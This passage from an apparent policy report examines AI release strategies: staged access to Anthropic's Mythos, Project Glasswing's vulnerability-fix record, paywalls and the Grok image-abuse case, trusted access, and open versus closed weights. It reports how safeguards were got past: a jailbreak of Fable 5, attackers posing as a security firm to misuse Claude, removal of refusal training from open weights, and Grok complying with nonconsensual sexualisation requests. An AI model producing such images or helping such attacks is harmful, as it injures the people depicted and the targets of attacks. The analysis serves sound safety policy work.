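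Anthropic attributed its decision to the model's large increase in capabilities and said explicitly that it did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Critics could reasonably conclude that the policy had failed to catch a dangerous model. A kinder interpretation is that the policy covers a particular set of catastrophic risks and Anthropic noticed a different one. Either way, the restriction was voluntary, so there was no written rule for when it should end.

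### Unauthorised access

The restriction failed in at least one small way on the day of the announcement, when members of a private Discord channel got into the model, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's credentials and information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up.

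The group reportedly used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source said the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the access had spread beyond the contractor's environment or compromised its own systems.

Nobody seems to have been hurt, but a more malicious group might have used the same route. Choosing the 50 organisations carefully didn't help, because the weak point was a contractor. A company that stages access by user should check the people who can reach the model through its suppliers as carefully as it checks its customers. Hosted access at least limited the damage, because Anthropic could cancel the credentials.

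### How soon other models caught up

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic had an interest in sounding far ahead, and some evidence suggests that its lead was shorter for at least part of the work.

Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Rivals' models could therefore carry out real attacks within about three months of Anthropic's announcement. We can't tell from these incidents whether Google or OpenAI had caught up, because neither involved a comparison with Mythos Preview on the same task.

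Anthropic was never alone in being able to find flaws. It acknowledged in a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that many generally available models could already find large numbers of them, though not the most sophisticated ones, and couldn't exploit them as effectively. By November the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, had noticed several cases in which AI tools identified a bug and a different researcher then found it independently. So the head start on a particular flaw may have been much shorter than Anthropic's overall lead.

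In June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic itself released a new, better model in two forms. Anthropic described Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity. Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing.

From then on, the partners' head start depended on Fable 5's safeguards. That month, the government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak. The jailbreak mattered beyond Fable 5 because a technique that reliably removed those safeguards would have given everyone the abilities Anthropic was reserving for defenders.

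### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The number of flaws fixed during a head start is a more useful measure than the number found, because attackers can still use a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed. Suppose that a program has 1,000 flaws. During a head start, its maintainers find 800 of them, confirm 400 and fix 100, but only 60% of users install the fixes. When attackers get the same model, they can use 900 flaws against any user and all 1,000 against the users who haven't updated.

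By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity. The partners were searching their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 serious ones, but Anthropic's update doesn't give the number it fixed.

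Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the table tracks the results.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in Anthropic's public ledger | Not given | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed | 75, counting serious flaws only | 202 | 217 |

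The September figures come from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The November figures come from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), which reports a later analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. In those two months, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger and marked only 15 more flaws as fixed. After nearly seven months, the fixes came to about 0.6% of everything the model had flagged.

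That percentage makes the project look worse than it was, because many of the 37,966 findings were unconfirmed and the maintainers hadn't heard of most of them. It's fairer to count only the flaws maintainers knew about. The ledger listed 5,083 of these, excluding duplicates, withdrawn findings and those not yet reported, and maintainers had fixed about 4% of them.

The true figure may be higher. Anthropic said in May that it was probably undercounting, since some maintainers fix flaws without publishing a notice. In September its dashboard listed 421 fixes while the ledger listed 202, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two. Even 421 would have been only 1.6% of the findings at the time.

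The model may also have overrated what it found. Garrity looked at the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, had 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 of them. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. One maintainer's experience can't establish an error rate, but it shows how much work wrong reports can create for someone who didn't ask for them.

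Anthropic had expected some delay and explained it reasonably well in May. It reproduces each flaw, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainer, who needs two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By 8 October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but manually reviewed only about 6,000. It then released a scanner that lets maintainers request and check findings, and it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who wanted everything at once. This moved the bottleneck from Anthropic's manual review to the volunteer maintainers, who now had to check the findings.

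Garrity found that maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, so Anthropic's head start did not help with those flaws.

### Whether defenders used the head start

The large software companies probably did use it. Microsoft, one of the launch partners, issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 up to its November update, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many fixes as usual into one release. These figures don't isolate the effect of Project Glasswing, because companies were also using other AI tools. Hackaday credits AI tools in general for both the rise in fixes and the number of bugs that people found. Mozilla's 271 fixes are better evidence, because they came from tests of Mythos Preview itself.

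By November, defenders of open-source software had used very little of the head start. This matters for everyone, since the large companies build their own products on open-source code. Thousands of unfixed flaws were also now listed in reports and databases, which created a new risk because a thief who stole such a list wouldn't need an advanced model to find the flaws.

Patch counts are an imperfect test because they treat all flaws alike. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws added to the main public catalogue in 2026, only around 200 were on the US government's list of flaws attackers were known to be exploiting. Fixing one of those 200 could prevent more harm than fixing 1,000 obscure ones. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose. To argue that maintainers fixed the right 217 flaws, Anthropic would have to show which attacks those flaws would have allowed.

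The results also suggest that Anthropic spent its money on the wrong part of the problem. It committed 25 times as much to usage credits as to donations for open-source security. Partners could use the credits to write fixes as well as to find flaws, but overworked volunteers need paid colleagues at least as much as they need a better scanner. In June, Anthropic said it would shift its support towards fixing flaws and getting people to install the fixes.

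In May, Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's own code, had used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is nearly ten times as many as the ledger showed for open-source projects after seven months. Anthropic gave no severity ratings for these flaws, so many may have been minor. Still, customers who could change their own code fixed more flaws with a weaker model than volunteers did with reports from a stronger one.

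### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages that were only days apart. In that time a company can learn, for example, that its servers can't handle the demand or that the model makes an obvious mistake in everyday work, but it won't learn much about rare misuse.

Ordinary customers waited a few days for Astra, but a maintainer needs two weeks on average to fix one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so the wait can't have given defenders a meaningful head start. Protection against misuse had to come mainly from limits on what the released model would do for customers.

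A short rollout can be reasonable if the model adds little risk. But if the model is well ahead of its rivals in a dangerous skill, the company should either restrict that skill or give defenders enough time to finish their repairs, and a rollout of a few days does neither on its own.

### Who has to wait

The developer usually picks the first users and tends to choose large, familiar organisations. All 11 of Anthropic's launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, sectors it admitted were not well represented in the first group. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

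That's a sensible standard if places are scarce, because one fix in widely used software protects everyone who installs it. A regional hospital would never meet the standard, but it benefits when its suppliers fix their products. It then has to install all those fixes, probably with a small technical staff and old equipment. The Cloud Security Alliance warned in April that security teams would be overwhelmed. Anthropic's partners could at least prepare for the large number of fixes, while the hospital had to handle them as they arrived.

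The two groups of partners came to about 200, but Anthropic believes hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will eventually need the most advanced tools for defence. In October it announced a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals who qualify, and moved the Glasswing members into one of those levels.

The choice of partners also affects competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, and a smaller rival without Mythos Preview would have found it harder to match their work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft used the model and also offered it to other participants through their cloud services. These companies run a large share of the world's software, so none of this proves favouritism. But an excluded competitor cannot tell whether Anthropic judged it less important or just less useful as a customer.

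Independent researchers have the weakest claim to early access under a standard based on critical software, although they are often best placed to check a developer's claims. Those who do get access may hesitate to publish anything unflattering in case they lose it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to deal with both problems. The board, rather than the developer, would decide who gets early access, so the developer couldn't punish critics by removing them. A more varied group of users would also reveal more of the ways people might use the model.

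For a security model, the board would need members who can tell a competent defender from a plausible attacker, and it would have to review applications quickly enough for defenders to use their head start. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing, but by June Anthropic was still choosing the partners itself.

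A developer can deal with part of the problem without a board. It can publish its criteria for early access, let anyone apply and ask applicants how quickly they fixed the last ten flaws reported to them. It could also set aside some places for qualified applicants it has never worked with, and fill them by lottery if too many apply. A lottery would be fairer than choosing from its existing contacts, and the developer could compare winners with losers to find out whether early access led to more fixes.

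## Free and paid tiers

After a model's general release, the developer no longer chooses customers individually, but it can still offer some of them less than others, usually through a freemium scheme. Companies adopt these schemes to make money, but the schemes could also limit harm. Most of that protection comes from measures a company could take without charging anyone.

### What charging adds

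| Mechanism | How it could limit harm | Does it need a charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Makes every account cost something | Yes |
| Payment identity | Ties an account to a card or bank | Yes, though an identity document can do the same job |
| Usage caps | Limit what one account can do in a day | No |
| Logs | Help the company to find misuse and ban accounts | No |
| Weaker free models | Give anonymous users less capable help | No; checked users could get the stronger model free |
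| Features for checked users | Keep risky tools from people with no good reason to have them | No |

Partnership on AI lists restricting access and monitoring use as advantages of hosted access, so a company can do both whether or not it charges. Charging can make both more effective. If users can open another free account in a minute, they can easily get around a cap of 20 messages a day, but they are less likely to do so if each new account costs $20. Card numbers also help the company recognise that several accounts belong to one customer and ban them together.

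Giving free users a weaker model helps prevent only misuse that needs a strong one. It might keep an anonymous user from finding a new flaw in a bank's software, but almost any model can write a cruel message. The weaker model may also be worse at recognising harmful requests, so it needs its own safety tests.

### What 1,000 accounts cost

A spammer who runs 1,000 accounts on a chatbot's free tier pays nothing for them. If each account needed a $20 monthly subscription, the spammer would pay $20,000 a month. The table compares this spammer with other abusers, using invented figures.

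| Abuser | Paid accounts | Monthly cost | Monthly gain | Does the price deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer who needs 1,000 accounts | 1,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| The same spammer, if paid accounts have much higher caps | 20 | $400 | $5,000 | No |
| Spammer who buys stolen card numbers at $2 each | 1,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Fraudster planning one large theft | 1 | $20 | $50,000 | No |
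| Man who wants to humiliate an ex-girlfriend | 1 | $20, or nothing extra if he already subscribes | No money | Sometimes |

Paying customers expect to use a product more, so the company raises their usage caps. If a free account can send 20 messages a day and a paid one 1,000, a spammer can replace 1,000 free accounts with 20 paid ones and send just as much. The price of each message deters him, but a generous subscription makes that price very low.

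The company can raise his costs again by catching him quickly. If it gives no refunds, he pays each month:

accounts in use × price × (30 ÷ days until a ban)

With 20 accounts at $20 a month each, he pays $400 if every account lasts the month. If the company bans each account after two days and he keeps replacing them, he pays $6,000, which is more than he earns. On a free tier, he would only have to spend time registering again. So price and monitoring work best together, at least against people who abuse a service in bulk for a small profit.

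A price that ordinary customers would accept won't stop the fraudster, because he needs only one account for one job. If he uses a stolen card, someone else pays for the subscription. Even the spammer in the first row may switch to a rival's free chatbot.

### Grok's image tool

The clearest trial of a paywall as a safety measure came in January 2026, with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In the summer of 2025, xAI had introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Desmarais, 2026, Euronews). In late December, users of X, the social network xAI owns, began replying to photos of women and children and asking Grok to undress them. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly from its own X account. Simple requests worked, without any need to trick the system, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*.

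Interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). X had offered the tool free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The limits evidently did little to hold down the total, because so many people each needed only a few images.

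Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

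The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, also used AI. It found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and extrapolated to the 4.6 million images Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

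With a sample that large, sampling error would change the 65% by less than one percentage point. The nonprofit's definition of a sexualized image matters much more, because it covers anyone in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. The nonprofit did not examine the prompts or original photos, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million images may therefore include some of adults who had asked for a picture of themselves, so the figure isn't a count of victims.

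The estimate for children is less precise. The nonprofit found 101 such images in its sample and scaled that count up to 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age add more uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000, but the true number could be lower.

### The paywall and its gaps

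On 9 January Grok began responding to image requests with a message that image generation was "currently limited to paying subscribers" and a link to the payment page. xAI said it wanted to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Scottish magazine Holyrood noted that subscribers have given X their names and payment details.

A payment is weak proof of identity, though, because people can use a prepaid card or someone else's. A month earlier, the European Commission had fined X €120 million, partly for selling blue "verified" badges without proper identity checks, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

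The paywall also had large gaps. Kotaku, citing The Verge, reported that anyone could still use the "Edit image" button on X, or Grok's own website or app, without paying. Almost a week later, on 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures with the button.

Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images from Grok's public account fell significantly after the paywall. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found that verified users had made 22% of the images in its sample before the change and almost all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had subscribed, the paywall would have cut the account's output by 78%. At the pace of early January, the account would still have produced more than 100,000 images a day. The paywall would have prevented less than 78% of the harm, since some free users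 presumably moved to the button or the app.

On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also blocked all users from generating such images through Grok on X in places where they were illegal.

AI Forensics found that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half around New Year to under 10% on 13 and 14 January. A paywall alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because it changes how many people request images rather than what Grok will generate. It could lower the share only if subscribers made such images a much smaller share of their requests than other users did. AI Forensics concluded that X had added some safeguards.

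No study isolates the effect of charging in this case. X changed the price and the safeguards within days of each other while governments were threatening action, and the craze might have faded anyway. Introducing the paywall in some countries a few weeks before others, with the safeguards unchanged, would have been a clearer test. It would also have been indefensible, because X already knew the tool was producing sexualised images of children and should have switched it off.

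### What tests found afterwards

Reporters soon showed that Grok's own safeguards were still poor. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine journalists described uploading clothed photos of themselves and each other and asking the chatbot for sexualised or humiliating versions, often telling it that the person hadn't consented.

Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, according to the fuller version in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. With so few requests, the drop could be chance. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all the identical or near-identical requests they received. Reuters didn't report whether its journalists had paid for Grok, so the test can't show what effect the paywall had.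 But the rivals' refusals show that a developer can train or filter a model to reject these requests from all users.

Grok's website and app produced worse images than Grok did on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* describes full nudity and sexual acts in images from both the website and the app, and on 19 January the group was still finding pictures of people who appeared to be minors. Conger and colleagues found that, after the new rules, Grok on X largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

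Neither the paywall nor the new safeguards removed pictures that Grok had already posted. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample were still online on 15 January.

X kept developing the product. In April it updated the box where users write posts with a photo editor that can make changes using Grok, according to Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now*.

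### How regulators reacted

The British prime minister's office called the paywall "insulting" to victims and said it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok entirely, and California opened an investigation.

Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and began a formal investigation a week later. It could examine how the images spread on X, but not how the separate Grok service created them. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover pictures a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or other users can see them. So Ofcom had the least power over Grok's website and app, which X had also left outside the paywall.

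By mid-October, Ofcom had narrowed its investigation of X to the company's duties on illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. During the investigation, it found that accounts without an age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this immediately. This suggests that an open investigation can lead a company to change its product before it is fined.

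The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to examine whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. Vergnolle, who studied X's three annual risk reports, found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not decided the case by early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

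These cases concern whether X assessed and reduced the risk, so charging for the tool doesn't settle them. If a company puts a tool behind a paywall, a regulator will probably still ask what else it did about the risk.

### Trusted access

Some features are dangerous in the wrong hands but useful to people with a legitimate use for them. Under trusted access, a developer unlocks such a feature only for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. This keeps out different people than a paywall does. A well-funded criminal can afford a subscription but may struggle to prove that a hospital has hired him to test its network.

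Anthropic reserves Mythos 5 for trusted partners, and its October programme extends this approach to other security professionals who qualify. OpenAI, by contrast, opened GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT customers, whose subscriptions did not show what they wanted the model for.

A good check covers the particular job as well as the person, because a qualified expert can still misuse a tool. The table is a proposal for how a developer could do this in two fields.

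| | Security testing | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant proves | Who they are, and that the system's owner has agreed to the test | Who they are, and that their institution's safety committee has approved the experiment |
| What the developer unlocks | Working attacks on the named systems | Detailed help with the named experiment |
| What ends access | Attacks on other systems, a shared login or the end of the contract | Questions about unrelated dangerous organisms, or a change of employer |

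Strict checks are probably easier to justify in biology than in computer security. Fewer people need detailed help with dangerous organisms, and most of them work for institutions that already keep the necessary paperwork. Security work is more scattered, and one person may maintain an important program alone in the evenings.

Cancelling a trusted account doesn't take back an attack program or laboratory method the user has already copied. Developers therefore need to read the logs of trusted accounts more closely than the logs of ordinary ones. It also makes sense for access to expire after a few months unless the user renews it.

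Checking the account holder isn't enough if someone else can log in, as the Discord group did with Mythos Preview. A hardware security key for each user would make a stolen password much less useful, though it wouldn't stop a trusted employee from entering requests for a friend.

Checks also reject honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a security feature and 10 of them are criminals. A check that catches nine of the criminals but wrongly turns away 5% of everyone else rejects about 500 honest applicants. That may be worthwhile if one of the nine would have shut down a hospital, but not if all nine could download an equally good tool elsewhere. To judge a real programme, outsiders would need to know how many people applied, how many the developer rejected and how many lost access later.

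### Who pays and who is shut out

A free tier exposes the most people to a product's flaws. If a chatbot encourages emotional dependence, offering it free will harm more people than charging for it, particularly teenagers without bank cards. But the heaviest users have the most reason to subscribe, and they may be at greatest risk. Free access also does a lot of good for people who can't afford a tutor or a lawyer. It's usually better to remove the risky feature from unverified accounts, or fix it for everyone, than to charge for the whole product.

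In Grok's case, the people most obviously harmed were the women and children in the photos, not the users, and knowing that their abusers had paid did not help them. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* describes public anger that harm had become "a paid-for capability", but it also suggests that payment records could help track offenders.

That's a reasonable defence of payment identity, provided the company searches its logs, bans offenders and answers the police. But the company has an incentive not to, because it loses a customer each time it bans a subscriber. Subscriptions can also pay for better safeguards, but nothing guarantees that they will. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users.

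A company can avoid much of this conflict by asking whether a feature has a legitimate use that a check could confirm. Attack code has such a use, since defenders need it to test their own systems. No tier should include a feature for undressing strangers in images without their consent, because it has no legitimate use to confirm.

Small defenders have the fairest complaint about trusted access. Large firms have lawyers, company email addresses and staff to fill in forms. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have none of these, and a fee of $20 a month adds up to $240 a year for unpaid work. The same fee is a much larger share of income in a poorer country.

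The developer can waive the fee for anyone who passes the check, but the check is harder to get right. Volunteers can prove they control a project by adding a code to its public page, and years of published fixes are at least as good a reference as a job title. People the developer rejects should get a reason and a quick appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision, since the flaws in their software stay unfixed while they wait.

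## Keeping weights and code closed

Staged access, usage caps and trusted accounts work only while the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Someone who runs a downloaded copy has no account to cap or cancel. So a developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its other measures and can't reverse the decision. It gives up far fewer of these measures if it publishes only the code.

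### What closure gives a developer

Suppose that a month after a release, someone finds a prompt that gets the model to write working ransomware. If the model is closed, the developer can search its logs for accounts that used the prompt, ban them and add a filter the same day. If the filter fails, the developer can withdraw the model. Both measures apply to every user, including those who don't want them.

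If the weights are public, the developer doesn't know who has a copy or what they ask it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who want to exploit a flaw have a reason to keep the faulty version.

Companies that run an open-weight model for their own customers can add monitoring and filters, but an attacker running a private copy won't. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for two open-weight models, warns that some companies will need to add these safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

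Refusal training is part of what a model has learned, so it is included in the released weights, but other people can remove it with further training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, removed it from the larger of the two OpenAI models before that model's release. The altered model refused almost no harmful requests, and the extra training could be done without making it worse at other work. Users had already published "uncensored" versions of several open models.

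A developer can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which is harder to undo. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the same halving. So halving the data had little visible effect, though a stricter filter might do more.

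### How closure fails

A single leak can undo the decision to keep a model's weights closed. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company had begun giving copies to approved researchers. Keeping every copy on the developer's own servers prevents this kind of leak, but an employee or an intruder could still steal the file. The thief could use the model as freely as someone who had downloaded an open one, and the developer might not know about the theft. Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 was partly meant to protect weights from such theft.

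Rivals can also build an equivalent model themselves, as several groups did with GPT-2. Training now costs far more, but a rival needs only a model that is good enough at the same dangerous task.

A cheaper method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. The developer's model may acquire some of the better model's skill, even though the developer never sees the weights. The better model's owner can cap usage and ban accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk, but it can't hide the answers from customers who pay for them.

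Distillation doesn't always work. Wallace and colleagues trained their model on a stronger internal OpenAI model's successful solutions to hacking puzzles, and it didn't improve. But their model was already heavily trained, so a rival starting from a weaker one might gain more. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a rival's progress comes from copying and how much from its own research.

Finally, people can misuse a closed model through the hosted service. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a research page on AI hacking skills, they used Claude to break complex attacks into smaller steps and automated 80–90% of the operations.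 A request for a small step, such as listing the services that run on a server, looks much the same from an attacker as from an administrator.

Anthropic's safeguards didn't prevent the break-ins, but its monitoring let it discover the campaign, ban the accounts and warn the targets. If the attackers had used downloaded weights, Anthropic would have had no logs to examine. OpenAI's risk estimates also allow for safeguards failing. To judge what an attacker could already get from its hosted o3 model, Wallace and colleagues assumed that a determined person could get past o3's refusals, so they tested its knowledge of biology with the refusals removed.

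### How far behind open models are

Closing a model's weights keeps its abilities out of general circulation only until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured this lag using an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher rather than come statistically close. Epoch's October 2025 analysis found an average of three months.

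The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills separately in July 2026. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate for hacking, based on GLM-5.2's successor.

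| Published | What the test measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. The general lag grew slightly between Epoch's two estimates, while AISI's range for hacking fell from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. The October estimate is near the top of AISI's newer range, but it comes from a different set of tests.

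AISI's range also doesn't show how the lag differed between short and long tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. The longer test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking.

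Open models lag much further behind closed ones at some kinds of hacking than at others. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports tests by Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but far worse at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78%). The same article describes a joint US and UK test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

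The true gap may be wider than the averages. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, which the averages therefore leave out. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

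### What the lag does to the value of withholding

Suppose that publishing a leading model's weights would add 10 units of misuse a month, and that another developer will release an equally capable open model either way. Keeping the weights closed prevents 40 units of misuse if the other model appears after four months, and 70 if it takes seven. Once that model is out, anyone who wants a copy without safeguards can download it, so keeping the first model closed mostly shifts misuse to the other one.

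Publishing a model that is no better than the open ones adds hardly any risk of misuse. Keeping a model closed can therefore be a valuable protection against misuse at the company with the best model and nearly useless at a company four months behind. But either company still needs control of the weights to correct or switch off a model that does things nobody asked for.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers have something similar without the safeguards. Four to seven months is enough for a large software company to fix many of the flaws in its own software, but not for volunteer maintainers working at the pace they managed during Project Glasswing.

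An open model can also be dangerous before it catches up with closed models, because it's cheap to run. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if success is partly a matter of luck, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

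### OpenAI's open-weight release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Sam Altman had postponed the release twice. In June he said that OpenAI's researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time. In July, about a week before the new launch date, he said the company wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and pointed out that nobody could take the weights back once they were out. The models came out less than four weeks after he announced the second delay.

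Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that this tests only the version the developer releases, while a determined attacker can train it further. So they tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

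OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. High capability in biology means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the altered model with o3 because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
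| Extra training | Removed refusals; taught the model specialist tasks with a web browser | Used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions |
| Effect | Large gains on many tests | Little or no gain |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of four main tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Compared with open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

Part of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the estimated score of human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, the altered version scored about the same as o3.

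In the hacking tests, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. Many of its failures came from mistakes such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

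METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement before OpenAI ran the final tests. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight, including five of the six that METR had marked as most urgent.

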